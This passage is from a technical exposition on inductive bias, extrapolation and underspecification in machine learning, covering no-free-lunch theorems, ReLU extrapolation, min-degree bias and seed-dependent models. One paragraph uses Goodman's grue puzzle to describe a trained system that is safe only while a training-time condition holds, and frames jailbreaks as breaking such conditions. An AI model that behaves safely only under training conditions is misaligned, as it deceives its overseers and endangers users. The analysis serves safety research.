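A prediction in a region without samples depends on both the data and the bias, so Varshney and Alemzadeh's phrase "completely dependent" is too strong a description of the output. If the second braking distance had been 50 metres instead of 40, the straight line would have given 130 metres at the higher speed. The connection between the sampled and unsampled regions, however, does depend entirely on the bias. Without some assumption about how braking distance varies with speed, measurements at 10 and 20 have no bearing on what happens at 40. Whether the output is correct depends on how well that assumption matches the real relationship,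 and the straight line fits perfectly at the two measured speeds but badly at the third.

### Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem

In *The lack of a priori distinctions between learning algorithms* (1996), David Wolpert extended the reasoning of the voter table to learning methods in general. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a compact version for two labels and a finite number of possible inputs. Let $D$ be the true distribution, $S$ a sample of $n$ examples from it (fewer than there are possible inputs), and $A(S)$ the function that method $A$ returns. Write $L_{D\setminus S}$ for the error rate on examples outside the sample. Then for every method $A$,

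$$\mathbb E_{D\sim\,\mathcal U,\ S\sim D^n}\big[L_{D\setminus S}(A(S))\big]=\tfrac12 .$$

The symbol $\mathcal U$ stands for a uniform average over all possible true distributions. In Wolpert's original version, the inputs can occur with any frequencies, and he averages only over the ways of labelling them. Every labelling counts equally, including the vast majority that have no pattern.

In cross-validation, a standard practice, a developer trains several candidate methods on part of the data and chooses the one with the fewest errors on the rest. Anti-cross-validation would choose the one with the most errors. By Wolpert's theorem, the two procedures do equally well on average outside the training set. The theorem concerns what anyone can prove about a learning method without making assumptions about the function it has to learn. Wolpert did not claim that the two procedures do equally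 well in practice.

Most critics have attacked the uniform average. If every labelling is equally probable, the label of each unseen input is a fresh coin toss, however many other labels the learner has seen. Rao and colleagues concluded in 1995 that the theorem describes "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible", so it would be no surprise that all methods are equal there. Wolpert replied that one could weight the average to favour any method as easily as its rival, so the user of a method has to justify the weighting that favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because he gives no good reason for choosing the uniform average, or for assigning probabilities to possible worlds at all.

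They keep a weaker statement that needs no average. Any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such method does well. If the truth is C, a learner that always completes the voter table with A gets both missing rows wrong, while one that always chooses C gets them right. This weaker result is still a problem for a safety claim, because a developer faces one world, not an average over all of them, and the six training rows are the same whether A or C is right.

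According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), an inner product between two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target function, governs how well any supervised learner performs. An inner product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so it is large when both vectors have their large entries in the same places. One can read it as a measure of how well the learner's preferences match the functions that actually occur.

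### Learners that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also reject the premise that a learner receives only the sample. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model. The model is a hypothesis class in empirical risk minimisation and a prior in a Bayesian method. The user chooses the model for each application, so the bias belongs to that choice rather than to the method. On this view, a method should be judged on whether it makes good use of the model it is given, and it makes little sense to ask whether the method is justified in all possible worlds.

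Learning theory can answer that. If the hypothesis class $\mathcal F$ is finite, the expected risk of the function with the fewest training errors exceeds the lowest risk in the class by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal F|}{2n}} .$$

This holds for every true distribution, as long as the examples are drawn from it independently. With a million functions and 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 2.6 percentage points. A method that picked the function with the most training errors would approach the worst function in the class at the same rate. For any given model, minimising errors is therefore better than maximising them. The no-free-lunch theorem does not contradict this, because it rules out only a model that suits every situation.

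The reply works well for average accuracy but much less well for rare cases. The risk in this bound is an average over all inputs, so the guarantee of 2.6 points still holds if the learner is wrong every time on an input that occurs once in 100,000 cases. The justification for an answer in the unseen region has to come entirely from the model.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the model needs its own justification, which has to come from outside the method. For braking distances, that justification comes from mechanics. The philosopher Elliott Sober made the related point that although every inference from the seen to the unseen needs some assumption, they don't necessarily all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. This makes the model easier to justify, because an engineer can defend a specific claim about friction without proving that the universe is orderly. But that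 claim will rest on earlier observations and further assumptions, which need justifying in turn, with no obvious end.

Neural networks do not fit this account well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it is contentious whether method and model can be separated at all in deep learning. The developer of a large network has usually not written down any assumption about rare inputs. The bias comes from the architecture, the optimiser and the other sources described earlier, and one has to discover what it implies for a given input.

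### Whether the world favours simple rules

Another reply is that the actual world is nothing like Wolpert's average. Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and Wilson argued in a 2024 position paper that real datasets and machine-learning models share low-complexity structure, and that this is why one class of models can generalise across many domains. Wilson's soft bias towards simple functions is a way to exploit this structure.

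Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute the success of these methods. They ask what "low complexity" is relative to, and why anyone should expect it in the next problem. Their example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19. A learner observes $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$ and has to predict $f(0)$. About 288 quintillion functions fit, divided equally among the 19 possible answers. Most people would choose $f(x)=x$ and predict 0. But

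$$f(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

fits the three observations too, and predicts 9.

Preferring a small hypothesis class does not decide between $f(x)=x$ and its rival. This preference is the usual advice, because a function from a small class that fits the data is less likely to fit by accident, but here the two functions belong to classes of the same size. There are 361 straight lines in the class containing $f$, and 361 functions of the form $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$ in the class containing its rival. The second class looks contrived, but the standard measures of complexity in learning theory are the same for both, because they depend on how flexible a class is and do not change when the same fixed function is added to every member.

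Past success alone also gives no reason to prefer one answer over another in unseen cases. Suppose a learner has found that straight lines worked in every problem it has met. Each past problem is now a single example and the next problem is an unseen input, so the counting argument applies to whole problems too. Ebtekar and colleagues extend the point to evolution with a toy population of creatures. Each creature is born with a fixed function and dies at its first wrong answer. If the initial population contains all functions in equal numbers, the survivors of three tests do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection can produce creatures that generalise only if some functions were more common from the start.

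This rules out a proof that assumes nothing, but past success still counts as evidence, since anyone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow already trusts some inferences of this kind. The more specific difficulty for rare cases is that the record of simple rules that worked is itself a sample, taken mostly from inputs common enough for someone to have checked the answers.

### Grue, and "safe while a condition holds"

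In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that "expect the pattern to continue" is not a usable rule until someone specifies which pattern. Call an object *grue* if somebody examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Emeralds first examined after the date will be green if the green pattern continues, but blue if the grue pattern continues.

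Which pattern counts as simple depends on the language one starts with. Defining "grue" in terms of green and blue requires mentioning a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (which swaps the two colours) as basic words would have to mention the date to define "green". Ebtekar and colleagues use a mathematical counterpart of this argument against appeals to simplicity. Any prior can pass for a preference for short descriptions, because one can always devise a code that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever the prior makes most probable.

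They then apply Goodman's puzzle to AI safety. Suppose developers train a system on examples of safe responses. Let $E$ be a condition that holds throughout training but fails at some point in later use. Define "saferous" to mean safe while $E$ holds and dangerous otherwise. All the training examples are both safe and saferous, so they fit either description equally well. A system that had learned "saferous" would become dangerous when $E$ failed. In the voter table, let $E$ be the condition that voters 1 and 2 do not both vote −1. Function C equals the majority while $E$ holds and is wrong on both rows where $E$ fails.

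The condition can be almost anything that the training data never varied. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a language model's safety training, can be seen as introducing such a condition. The puzzle shows that the data permit the dangerous function, but not how likely training is to produce it. That likelihood depends on the bias of the particular system, and researchers can study which completions networks favour and how much separately trained models differ.

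### Universal induction as a standard

Even if every learner needs a bias, we can still ask how well any learner could do with the information available. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a standard for this, based on a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff's predictor runs every possible computer program as a forecaster and averages the forecasts, giving a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of about $2^{-\ell}$. Ebtekar and colleagues measure performance by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened, summed over the whole sequence of data.

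If program $i$ has weight $w_i$ and gives the data $x$ the probability $\nu_i(x)$, the average gives the data a probability of at least $w_i\nu_i(x)$. Taking logarithms shows that the average's total loss exceeds the program's by at most $\log_2(1/w_i)$, which is roughly the program's length in bits. For a 100-bit program, the excess is therefore at most about 100 bits, however long the data continue.

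Program length depends on the programming language, which brings back the problem with "grue". The proposal is to measure length relative to everything the observer already has. Ebtekar and colleagues give the programs access to a store of background information, $q$, which might contain the web, existing software and earlier datasets. A method that someone has already published then needs only a short program to fetch it. They call this starting point the information vantage point, and write $M^q$ for Solomonoff's predictor with access to $q$. For a rival predictor $\mu_p$ with code $p$, they prove that

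$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\ \le\ MI^q(p:x)+\text{constant}.$$

Here $L$ is the total log loss, and $MI^q(p:x)$ is the amount of information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in the background $q$. A rival can therefore do much better only if its code already includes facts about the answers. A second theorem shows that no short procedure, even a randomised one, can reliably generate such code from the background information.

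In principle, this would let researchers tell whether an error comes from a poor algorithm or poor data. Some image classifiers use the scenery behind a bird to tell water birds from land birds, and misclassify water birds on land. If $M^q$, trained on the same pictures, avoided this mistake, the algorithm could be improved. If $M^q$ made the mistake too, the pictures and the background information would not support the right answer, and the developer would have to add whatever knowledge leads people to it.

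Nobody can run this test exactly, because calculating $M^q$ would require knowing which programs eventually stop producing output, and Turing proved that no general procedure can determine this. Some philosophers also reject Solomonoff's method as a standard for induction. Ebtekar and colleagues say they cannot promise that $M^q$ will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative will be much better.

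The guarantee is also weak for rare cases. It limits the total loss over a whole sequence, and one event can account for all of that loss. Under a limit of 20 bits, $M^q$ could still give one rare event a probability a million times smaller than its rival does. The theorem also covers only log loss, under which a predictor can hedge by spreading its probabilities, whereas a car must either brake or not. For predictions that are simply right or wrong, there is a sequence on which $M^q$ is wrong every time, although either always predicting "yes" or always predicting "no" would be right at least half the time.

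The forecast for an event that has never happened depends even on how past data enter the calculation. If a long run of zeros is the beginning of the sequence that $M^q$ is predicting, the probability it gives to a 1 next shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. If the run is instead part of the background information and the prediction starts afresh, the probability of a 1 stays above a fixed positive level however long the run was. The guarantee for the first version concerns loss over the whole history, while the guarantee for the second concerns only loss on the new data.

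### How often an input occurs and what its right output is

Varshney and Alemzadeh's epistemic uncertainty covers ignorance of the true distribution of inputs and labels together. For rare cases it helps to split that distribution into two factors,

$$f(x,y)=f(x)\,f(y\mid x),$$

where the first is how often an input occurs and the second is how probable each label is once the input is given. A developer can know one of them well and the other not at all. In Wolpert's theorem the frequencies of the inputs can be anything, and the result would be the same if the learner knew them exactly. Knowing that voters 1 and 2 both vote −1 in one meeting out of 10,000 is no help in deciding whether the right function is A or C.

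The probability of an unseen region limits how much errors there can add to the overall error rate. If that probability is one in 10,000 and the error rate inside the region is unknown, the region adds between 0 and 0.01 percentage points. That range is still wide where errors do great harm, and estimating the region's probability more precisely won't narrow it much.

Unlabelled recordings are enough to estimate how often an input occurs, for instance with the Good–Turing method. Finding the right output requires either labelled examples from the unseen region or a defensible assumption that connects that region to the rest of the data. For example, an engineer who trusts the formula for braking distance can apply it at 40 metres per second without knowing how often a car will go that fast.

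## What different learners output where they have no data

Suppose a car brakes at a constant 8 metres per second squared, which gives a braking distance of $v^2/16$ metres at speed $v$. A developer has accurate measurements at speeds spread evenly from 0 to 30 metres per second, and uses several learning methods to predict the distance at 50. The correct answer is 156 metres.

| Method | Prediction at 50 m/s | Speed at impact |
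|---|---|---|
| Fits a quadratic curve | 156 m | none |
| Continues in a straight line at the final slope | 131 m | 20 m/s |
| Copies the nearest measurement | 56 m | 40 m/s |
| Returns to the average of the training data | 19 m | 47 m/s |

The last column gives the speed at which the car would hit an obstacle if it began to brake at the predicted distance. These figures are idealised because they assume that each method fits the measurements perfectly and then follows its own rule exactly. A real network's final slope would be slightly off. All four methods could still score almost perfectly in a test at speeds between 0 and 30.

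The quadratic curve is right because the developer chose a hypothesis class that contains the true relationship. The nearest-neighbour method returns the measured distance for the most similar input, so it predicts 56 metres for every speed above 30. Decision trees do much the same, because all speeds above the tree's highest threshold get the same prediction. Neither method can predict a distance longer than the longest in its training data. Some machine-learned weather forecasts seem to have a similar limit for extreme storms. Neural networks can produce either the straight line or the return to the average.

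### Why many networks continue in a straight line

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With one input and one layer of such units, a network computes

$$f(v)=c+\sum_i a_i\max(0,\,w_iv+b_i).$$

Each unit adds one bend, at the speed where $w_iv+b_i=0$, and beyond the last bend the function is a straight line. A deeper network has a finite number of straight pieces, so it is also a straight line beyond its last bend.

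Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that a network's predictions usually start to follow a straight line close to the training data. Their theorem covers two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. Along any direction from the origin, the slope approaches a constant, and the difference between them shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. They also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths, and straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range always accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation.

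A ReLU network fails to extrapolate most curved relationships. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, networks trained on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions fitted well inside the training range but poorly outside it. Networks trained on linear functions extrapolated well, but only when the training data extended in every direction from the origin. If one input was always positive or never varied in training, the errors were much larger, even though the true relationship was a straight line. Xu and colleagues connect this to training sets that lack some combinations of features, such as photographs in which camels appear only in deserts.

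The activation function largely determines how a network extrapolates beyond its training data. Networks with tanh units, which flatten out at both ends, extrapolated tanh functions but not others. Two-layer networks with units that square their input extrapolated quadratics, but four-layer ones failed because repeated squaring produces higher powers. A developer can also change the input. A network that receives $v^2$ instead of $v$ only has to extend a straight line to get the braking distance right, although someone has to know enough mechanics to supply the square. Xu and colleagues use the same idea to explain why networks that operate on graphs can find shortest paths in graphs larger than any in training. These networks are designed to take a minimum, which is the non-linear step, so the learned parts only have to do linear steps.

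### Confidence far from the data

Straight lines have a worse consequence in classifiers. A typical classifier computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}}.$$

If the scores for two classes at distance $t$ in some direction are $0.3t$ and $0.1t$, the probability of the first class is $1/(1+e^{-0.2t})$, which is 73 per cent at $t=5$ and 99.995 per cent at $t=50$. The probability rises only because the gap between the two linear scores grows with distance, since the classifier has no more evidence at $t=50$ than at $t=5$.

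In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, in a ReLU network of any depth, the probability of some class tends to 1 as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction. This holds provided that no two classes have exactly the same slopes, and in a normally trained network they hardly ever do. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only moves the high confidence farther from the data. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because confidence is high far from the data.

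Many kernel methods behave in the opposite way. A kernel $k(x,x_i)$ measures the similarity between a new input and a training input, and the prediction is

$$f(x)=m+\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i).$$

The constant $m$ is the prior mean, the value the method assumes before it has any data, and the weights $\alpha_i$ come from training. A common choice of kernel is the Gaussian, $k(x,x_i)=e^{-(x-x_i)^2/2\ell^2}$. If $\ell$ is 5 metres per second, the measurement at 30 has a similarity of $e^{-8}$, about 0.0003, to the query at 50, and all the other measurements have less. The sum is therefore close to zero, and the prediction is close to $m$. The predicted braking distance at 50 metres per second is about 19 metres if the prior mean is the training average, and close to zero if the developer leaves the prior mean at zero, which is also common.

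This behaviour depends on a kernel that fades with distance. A polynomial kernel of degree two gives the quadratic curve. Xu and colleagues also treat a very wide network as a kernel method in their theorem. Its kernel grows with distance, which produces the straight line.

For classifiers built from Gaussian kernels, Hein and colleagues calculated how far away is far enough. Write the kernel as $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, where $r$ is the distance to a training point, and let $\alpha$ be a bound on how much the weights differ between classes. All $K$ class probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the nearest training point is at a distance of at least

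$$r=\sqrt{\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{\alpha}{\ln(1+K\epsilon)}}.$$

With ten classes, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=100$, a distance of 2.64 is enough to bring every probability between 9 and 11 per cent.

However, neural networks are not always overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move further from the training distribution, predictions often approach a constant, which tends to be close to the best prediction one could make without looking at the input. For squared error, that prediction is the average of the training targets, which is 19 metres in the braking example. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

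The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of distance from the training data. Hein's theorem describes what happens when an input is multiplied by an ever larger number. An image cannot be scaled up indefinitely because its pixel values have a fixed maximum, but an unusual photograph can still differ from the training photographs in many other ways. Hein and colleagues accept that their theorem does not directly apply to images, although they could still construct images that produced unjustified confidence.

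Reverting to the class frequencies is not necessarily cautious. If 99 per cent of the training images show no pedestrian, the best constant prediction is a 1 per cent chance of a pedestrian, and a car that acted on it would keep driving.

### The simplest polynomial that fits

Unlike speeds and pixels, the votes in the earlier table have no natural notion of "far away", since every input is a combination of +1 and −1 and a missing row is no further out than the others. To study what networks do in such cases, Abbe and colleagues train them on all combinations except a chosen set, which they call the unseen domain. These examples are therefore not missing by chance, and any regularity in the outputs on them comes from the learner.

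They describe the outputs with the Fourier–Walsh expansion. Every function of inputs $x_1,\dots,x_d$ that are each +1 or −1 can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of inputs:

$$f(x)=\sum_{T}\hat f(T)\prod_{i\in T}x_i .$$

Here $T$ runs over all subsets of the inputs, and the weight $\hat f(T)$ is the average of $f(x)$ times the product over all possible inputs. For the majority of three votes, the result agrees with voter 3 in six of the eight rows, so the weight of $x_3$ is $(6-2)/8=\tfrac12$. Doing this for every product gives

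$$\text{Maj}(x)=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3).$$

The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. The degree profile of a function lists the sum of its squared weights at each degree, starting with the highest. For the majority of three votes it is $(\tfrac14,0,\tfrac34,0)$, because the product of all three votes contributes $\tfrac14$ and the single votes together contribute $\tfrac34$. The lower of two profiles is the one with the smaller number at the first entry where they differ. For any training data, exactly one of the functions that fit it has the lowest profile, and this function is called the *min-degree interpolator*.

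In the voter table, voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training. At least one of $1-x_1$ and $1-x_2$ is therefore zero in every training row, and so is their product. A learner can add any multiple of $(1-x_1)(1-x_2)$ to the majority function without changing its fit to the data. Adding $\tfrac12x_3(1-x_1)(1-x_2)$ cancels the product of all three votes and leaves

$$\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+2x_3-x_1x_3-x_2x_3),$$

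which is the min-degree interpolator. For the votes (−1, −1, +1) it gives +1, although the true majority is −1. For (−1, −1, −1) it gives −3, which has the right sign but is not a possible result of the vote.

The four candidate functions from the earlier table can be compared with it:

| Function | Output for (−1, −1, +1) | Output for (−1, −1, −1) | Squared weight of $x_1x_2x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
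| A, true majority | −1 | −1 | 1/4 |
| B, copies voter 3 | +1 | −1 | 1/16 |
| C, returns +1 | +1 | +1 | 1/4 |
| D, opposite of voter 3 | −1 | +1 | 9/16 |
| Min-degree interpolator | +1 | −3 | 0 |

If the outputs must be +1 or −1, B has the lowest profile, so a learner with this bias would complete the table as if voter 3 had the tie-breaking vote.

Abbe and colleagues tested the example by hiding the three voters among 40 inputs and training four kinds of model on 32,768 examples without the missing combination. A random features model, a network in which only the last layer learns, found the min-degree interpolator, and a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, found it with a small deviation. Two other networks learned a mixture of the interpolator and the true majority. None of the four recovered the majority function, even though that function, unlike the min-degree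 interpolator, treats the three voters alike. Assuming symmetry between yes and no would have filled in the table correctly, but these networks' bias did not include that assumption.

### Proofs and experiments on the min-degree bias

For the random features model, Abbe and colleagues proved that the bias exists when the target depends on only a few of a very large number of inputs. Each unit in the fixed layer has random weights, and its output contains products of several inputs only in tiny amounts. Building a product of $k$ out of $d$ inputs from these units requires learned weights whose squared size is of order $d^k$. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights, so it uses a product of fewer inputs wherever the data allow. With 40 inputs, the squared size of the weights is roughly 40 times as large for a product of three as for a product of two.

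The theorem requires a suitable activation function. With ReLU units, the model is not biased toward a product of three inputs over a product of four. Proofs also exist for two simple kinds of linear network, one with only two layers, but they cover only linear targets with one input held constant during training. The evidence for Transformers and ordinary multi-layer networks is experimental.

In those experiments, the Transformer usually came very close to the min-degree interpolator, while ordinary multi-layer networks kept part of the true high-degree function, a share that Abbe and colleagues call the leakage. Higher learning rates increased the leakage, so the step size in training can affect the answer for an unseen input.

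The order of the inputs can also matter. In one test, the target was the product of two of 16 inputs, and one of the two was always +1 in training. The min-degree interpolator ignores this frozen input, so it is wrong whenever that input is −1. One Transformer let each position use only the earlier inputs and had no separate information about position. When the frozen input came first and the other input in the product came right after it, the leakage was 0.55, just enough to give the right sign in the unseen cases. When the two inputs changed places, the leakage was about zero and the answers in the unseen cases were wrong.

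The bias also helps to explain why networks trained on short problems often fail on longer ones. One example is the parity function, which multiplies together inputs that are each +1 or −1. Here a case's length is the number of inputs equal to −1. With 15 inputs, 94 per cent of all possible cases have a length of at most ten. When trained on only these cases, the min-degree interpolator fits them exactly but takes enormous values on the remaining 6 per cent. By a theorem of Abbe and colleagues, its average squared error over the full set is above one million, although the right answers are all +1 or −1. Real networks learned a mixture of this interpolator and the true parity function, with less of the parity function the shorter the training cases were.

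### Exceptions to the min-degree rule

A network has a min-degree bias only relative to some way of writing functions down. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, trained models to multiply two numbers when at least one of them was always 1. The min-degree interpolator is $x_1+x_2-1$. With inputs of −1, 0 and 1, instead of only −1 and +1, a Transformer at a moderate learning rate converged to approximately

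$$\tfrac12\big[x_1(1-x_1)+x_2(1-x_2)+x_1x_2(1+x_1x_2)\big],$$

which has degree four where degree one would have been enough.

For all nine possible pairs of inputs, this polynomial equals the smaller of the two numbers. Every training pair contains a 1, and the smaller of 1 and $y$ is $y$, which is also their product, so the rule fits all the training data. This comparison is very simple, even though the polynomial is complicated. The function is wrong on three of the four unseen pairs. For −1 and −1, the product is +1, but the Transformer's function gives −1 and the min-degree interpolator gives −3.

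Random features models also departed from the rule. In one case the target and the input $x_1$ were both always 1, so a constant would have fitted. In the limit of many inputs and units, the model instead learned $0.4x_1+0.6$, which depends partly on an input that had never varied. The rule held in other experiments, including one where a Transformer with whole-number inputs learned a constant. Pushkin and colleagues leave open what else determines which function a Transformer learns.

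Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) suggest in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that Transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits the data, as written in RASP-L, a small language whose instructions correspond to operations a Transformer performs easily. Their test case has 20 inputs of 0 or 1, and the target is 1 only if all of them are 1. In training, the last five inputs were always 1. The min-degree interpolator ignores inputs that never vary, so it would miss a 0 among the last five. The Transformer got every such case right. In RASP-L, a program that looks for a 0 anywhere takes one line, and making it skip the last five inputs would lengthen it.

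Abbe and colleagues replied that this is a boundary case because the target depends on every available input. In their experiments, the min-degree bias returned when they added irrelevant inputs. The two accounts may therefore describe different conditions, and neither paper claims that its rule applies everywhere.

The program account better predicts which tasks Transformers can extend to longer inputs. Zhou and colleagues trained models to add numbers and tested them on 50-digit sums in which a carry passes through every digit. All the models received markers that helped them match up the digits. They failed when they had to write the answer in the usual order. Most of those trained on more than 40 digits succeeded when they wrote the last digit first, because each step then needs only the carry from the step before. Both formats involve the same arithmetic, but they have different shortest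 programs. Finding the shortest program for a real data set is probably infeasible, so a developer can't use this account to calculate what a large model will do with a rare input.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* that different architectures can all follow a min-degree rule and still produce different outputs on unseen inputs, because each builds its functions from a different basic set. Their main example is a much simplified Transformer that reads short sequences in training and long ones in use. If it has a separate parameter for each position, the parameters for the later positions get no training and end up at zero. If the parameters depend only on the distance between two positions, those learned on short sequences also apply to long ones. This second design succeeds exactly when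 the task needs only distances that appeared in the training data.

Chen and colleagues also prove a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for this setting: no method can, for every possible task, work out from short examples alone how the additional positions affect the answer. What counts as simple depends on which terms are treated as basic, as in Goodman's "grue" example, and a network's architecture determines those terms.

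### Spectral bias and the parameter-to-function map

Researchers have proposed more general accounts of why networks tend to learn simple functions. One is spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn slow variations in a function before rapid ones. In very wide networks trained with squared error, each component of the error shrinks at its own rate,

$$\text{error}_k(t)=\text{error}_k(0)\,e^{-\lambda_kt},$$

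and $\lambda_k$ is usually larger for slower variations. Suppose that the rates are 1 for a slow wave and 0.01 for a rapid one. At $t=5$, training has removed more than 99 per cent of the error in the slow wave but only 5 per cent of the error in the rapid one. If the slow wave already fits the data, training stops before the rapid one has appeared, and the network fills gaps in the data smoothly. Abbe and colleagues note that the degree of a product of +1 and −1 inputs plays a similar role to frequency.

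One explanation, based on the parameter-to-function map, does not depend on the order of learning. Many parameter settings can produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. For example, a single unit with two inputs, each +1 or −1, outputs +1 if $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ is positive and −1 otherwise. If all three parameters are drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the unit always outputs +1 with probability 1/12 and computes "at least one input is +1" with probability 1/16.

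Suppose the training data contain three of the four possible inputs, all labelled +1, and (−1, −1) is missing. Only two functions fit these data. One outputs +1 for every input, and the other outputs −1 only for (−1, −1). Of the random settings that fit, four in seven output +1 for the missing input, so the unit is biased towards the constant function before any training method has been chosen. The bias is slight here, but in larger networks the probabilities of different functions can vary by many orders of magnitude.

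Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied the preference for simple functions in networks that classify combinations of yes-or-no inputs. They could predict the functions that ordinary training found by combining each function's estimated probability under random parameters with how well it fit the data. Complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones, but the network's preference for simple functions was strong enough to compensate. They could weaken that preference by changing the scale of the initial parameters, so it isn't inevitable in neural networks.

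These accounts make it less surprising that networks generalise at all. They also give some reason to trust a prediction for a rare case that follows the same simple rule as the common ones, but much less reason when the rare case is an exception. Suppose a warning light means "stop" in all but one unusual combination of conditions. If that combination is absent from the data, a bias towards simple functions will favour the rule without the exception. In related work from 2020, cited by Abbe and colleagues, networks relied only on the simplest useful features and ignored more complex ones that also predicted the answer.

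### Testing what a pretrained model assumes

In a large pretrained model, much of the bias comes from the pretraining data, so nobody can infer it from the architecture. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring it with an experiment they call an inductive bias probe. The experimenter chooses a theory the model might have absorbed, such as Newtonian mechanics, and generates many small data sets that obey it. They then fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each data set and examine its predictions for inputs outside that copy's data set. If the model's bias matches the theory, its predictions should be similar for situations that are the same under the theory.

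In their main example, Vafa and colleagues trained a Transformer on the paths of planets around their stars. It predicted future positions accurately, but when they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, its outputs did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. The outputs did not follow another consistent law either, since the formulas that best described them differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The researchers conclude that the model had learned rules specific to its original task.

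The model's good predictions of orbits were therefore poor evidence of the assumptions behind its output in a new task. The probe can reveal those assumptions only for theories that someone has thought to test, and fine-tuning may alter the assumptions it is meant to measure. Within those limits, a developer can use the probe to examine a model's bias directly, on cases where the theory gives the right answer.

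## Models that pass the same tests and differ on rare cases

Training the same network twice on the same data usually produces two different functions, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. A number called the random seed determines both. The two models may score equally well on the held-out test and still disagree about a rare case. This is called underspecification, meaning that one training procedure can return many models with equal test scores but different behaviour elsewhere.

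### The set of near-optimal predictors

Let $R_P(f)$ be the risk of a function $f$ under the training distribution $P$. The near-optimal predictors are the functions whose risk is within some tolerance $\epsilon$ of the lowest in the hypothesis class $\mathcal F$:

$$\mathcal F^*_\epsilon=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ R_P(f)\le \min_{g\in\mathcal F}R_P(g)+\epsilon\}.$$

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the same idea a Rashomon set, but defines it by empirical loss instead of true risk. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many members of this set. This causes harm when those members behave differently on inputs from another distribution.

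Rare cases enlarge the set of models that pass the same tests. Errors in a region of probability $p$ add at most $p$ to the error rate, so a tolerance of $p$ in the error rate allows any behaviour in that region if the model class is rich enough. For a region that turns up once in 100,000 cases, $p$ is 0.001 percentage points. A test on 10,000 examples measures an accuracy of 90 per cent with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, 300 times as large as $p$.

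The no-free-lunch results imply that such functions exist, but whether ordinary training returns them has to be tested. D'Amour and colleagues found that it can, even in a model with two parameters. They simulated an epidemic in which $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and $D$ is the number of days that person is infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference. The values $\beta=0.3$, $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$, $D=2$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early counts equally well. By the standard formula for this model, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5 per cent in the second. In the simulation, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which the fitting procedure started. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other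 data, such as how long patients shed the virus.

Underspecification differs from a structural conflict, in which the best test score requires a misleading feature. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink carried information that the image of the skin might lack, and any model with the best score had to use it. There is no ink if a clinic uses the model before a doctor has examined the patient. Retraining on the same data doesn't help, because every model with the best score relies on the ink. In an underspecified problem, some models with the same score lack the defect, but nothing in the training procedure favours them. A developer can then add a constraint that rules out the defective models without lowering test accuracy.

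### Retraining with only the seed changed

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training the same model many times, changing little more than the random seed. They checked that the models had nearly equal scores on the ordinary test, then compared them on stress tests, which check required behaviours that a random test set does not. A stress test can report accuracy separately for subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. It can also use inputs from a changed distribution, or alter an input in a way that shouldn't matter and see whether the output changes. If the models' scores vary widely on a stress test, the training procedure does not fully determine that behaviour.

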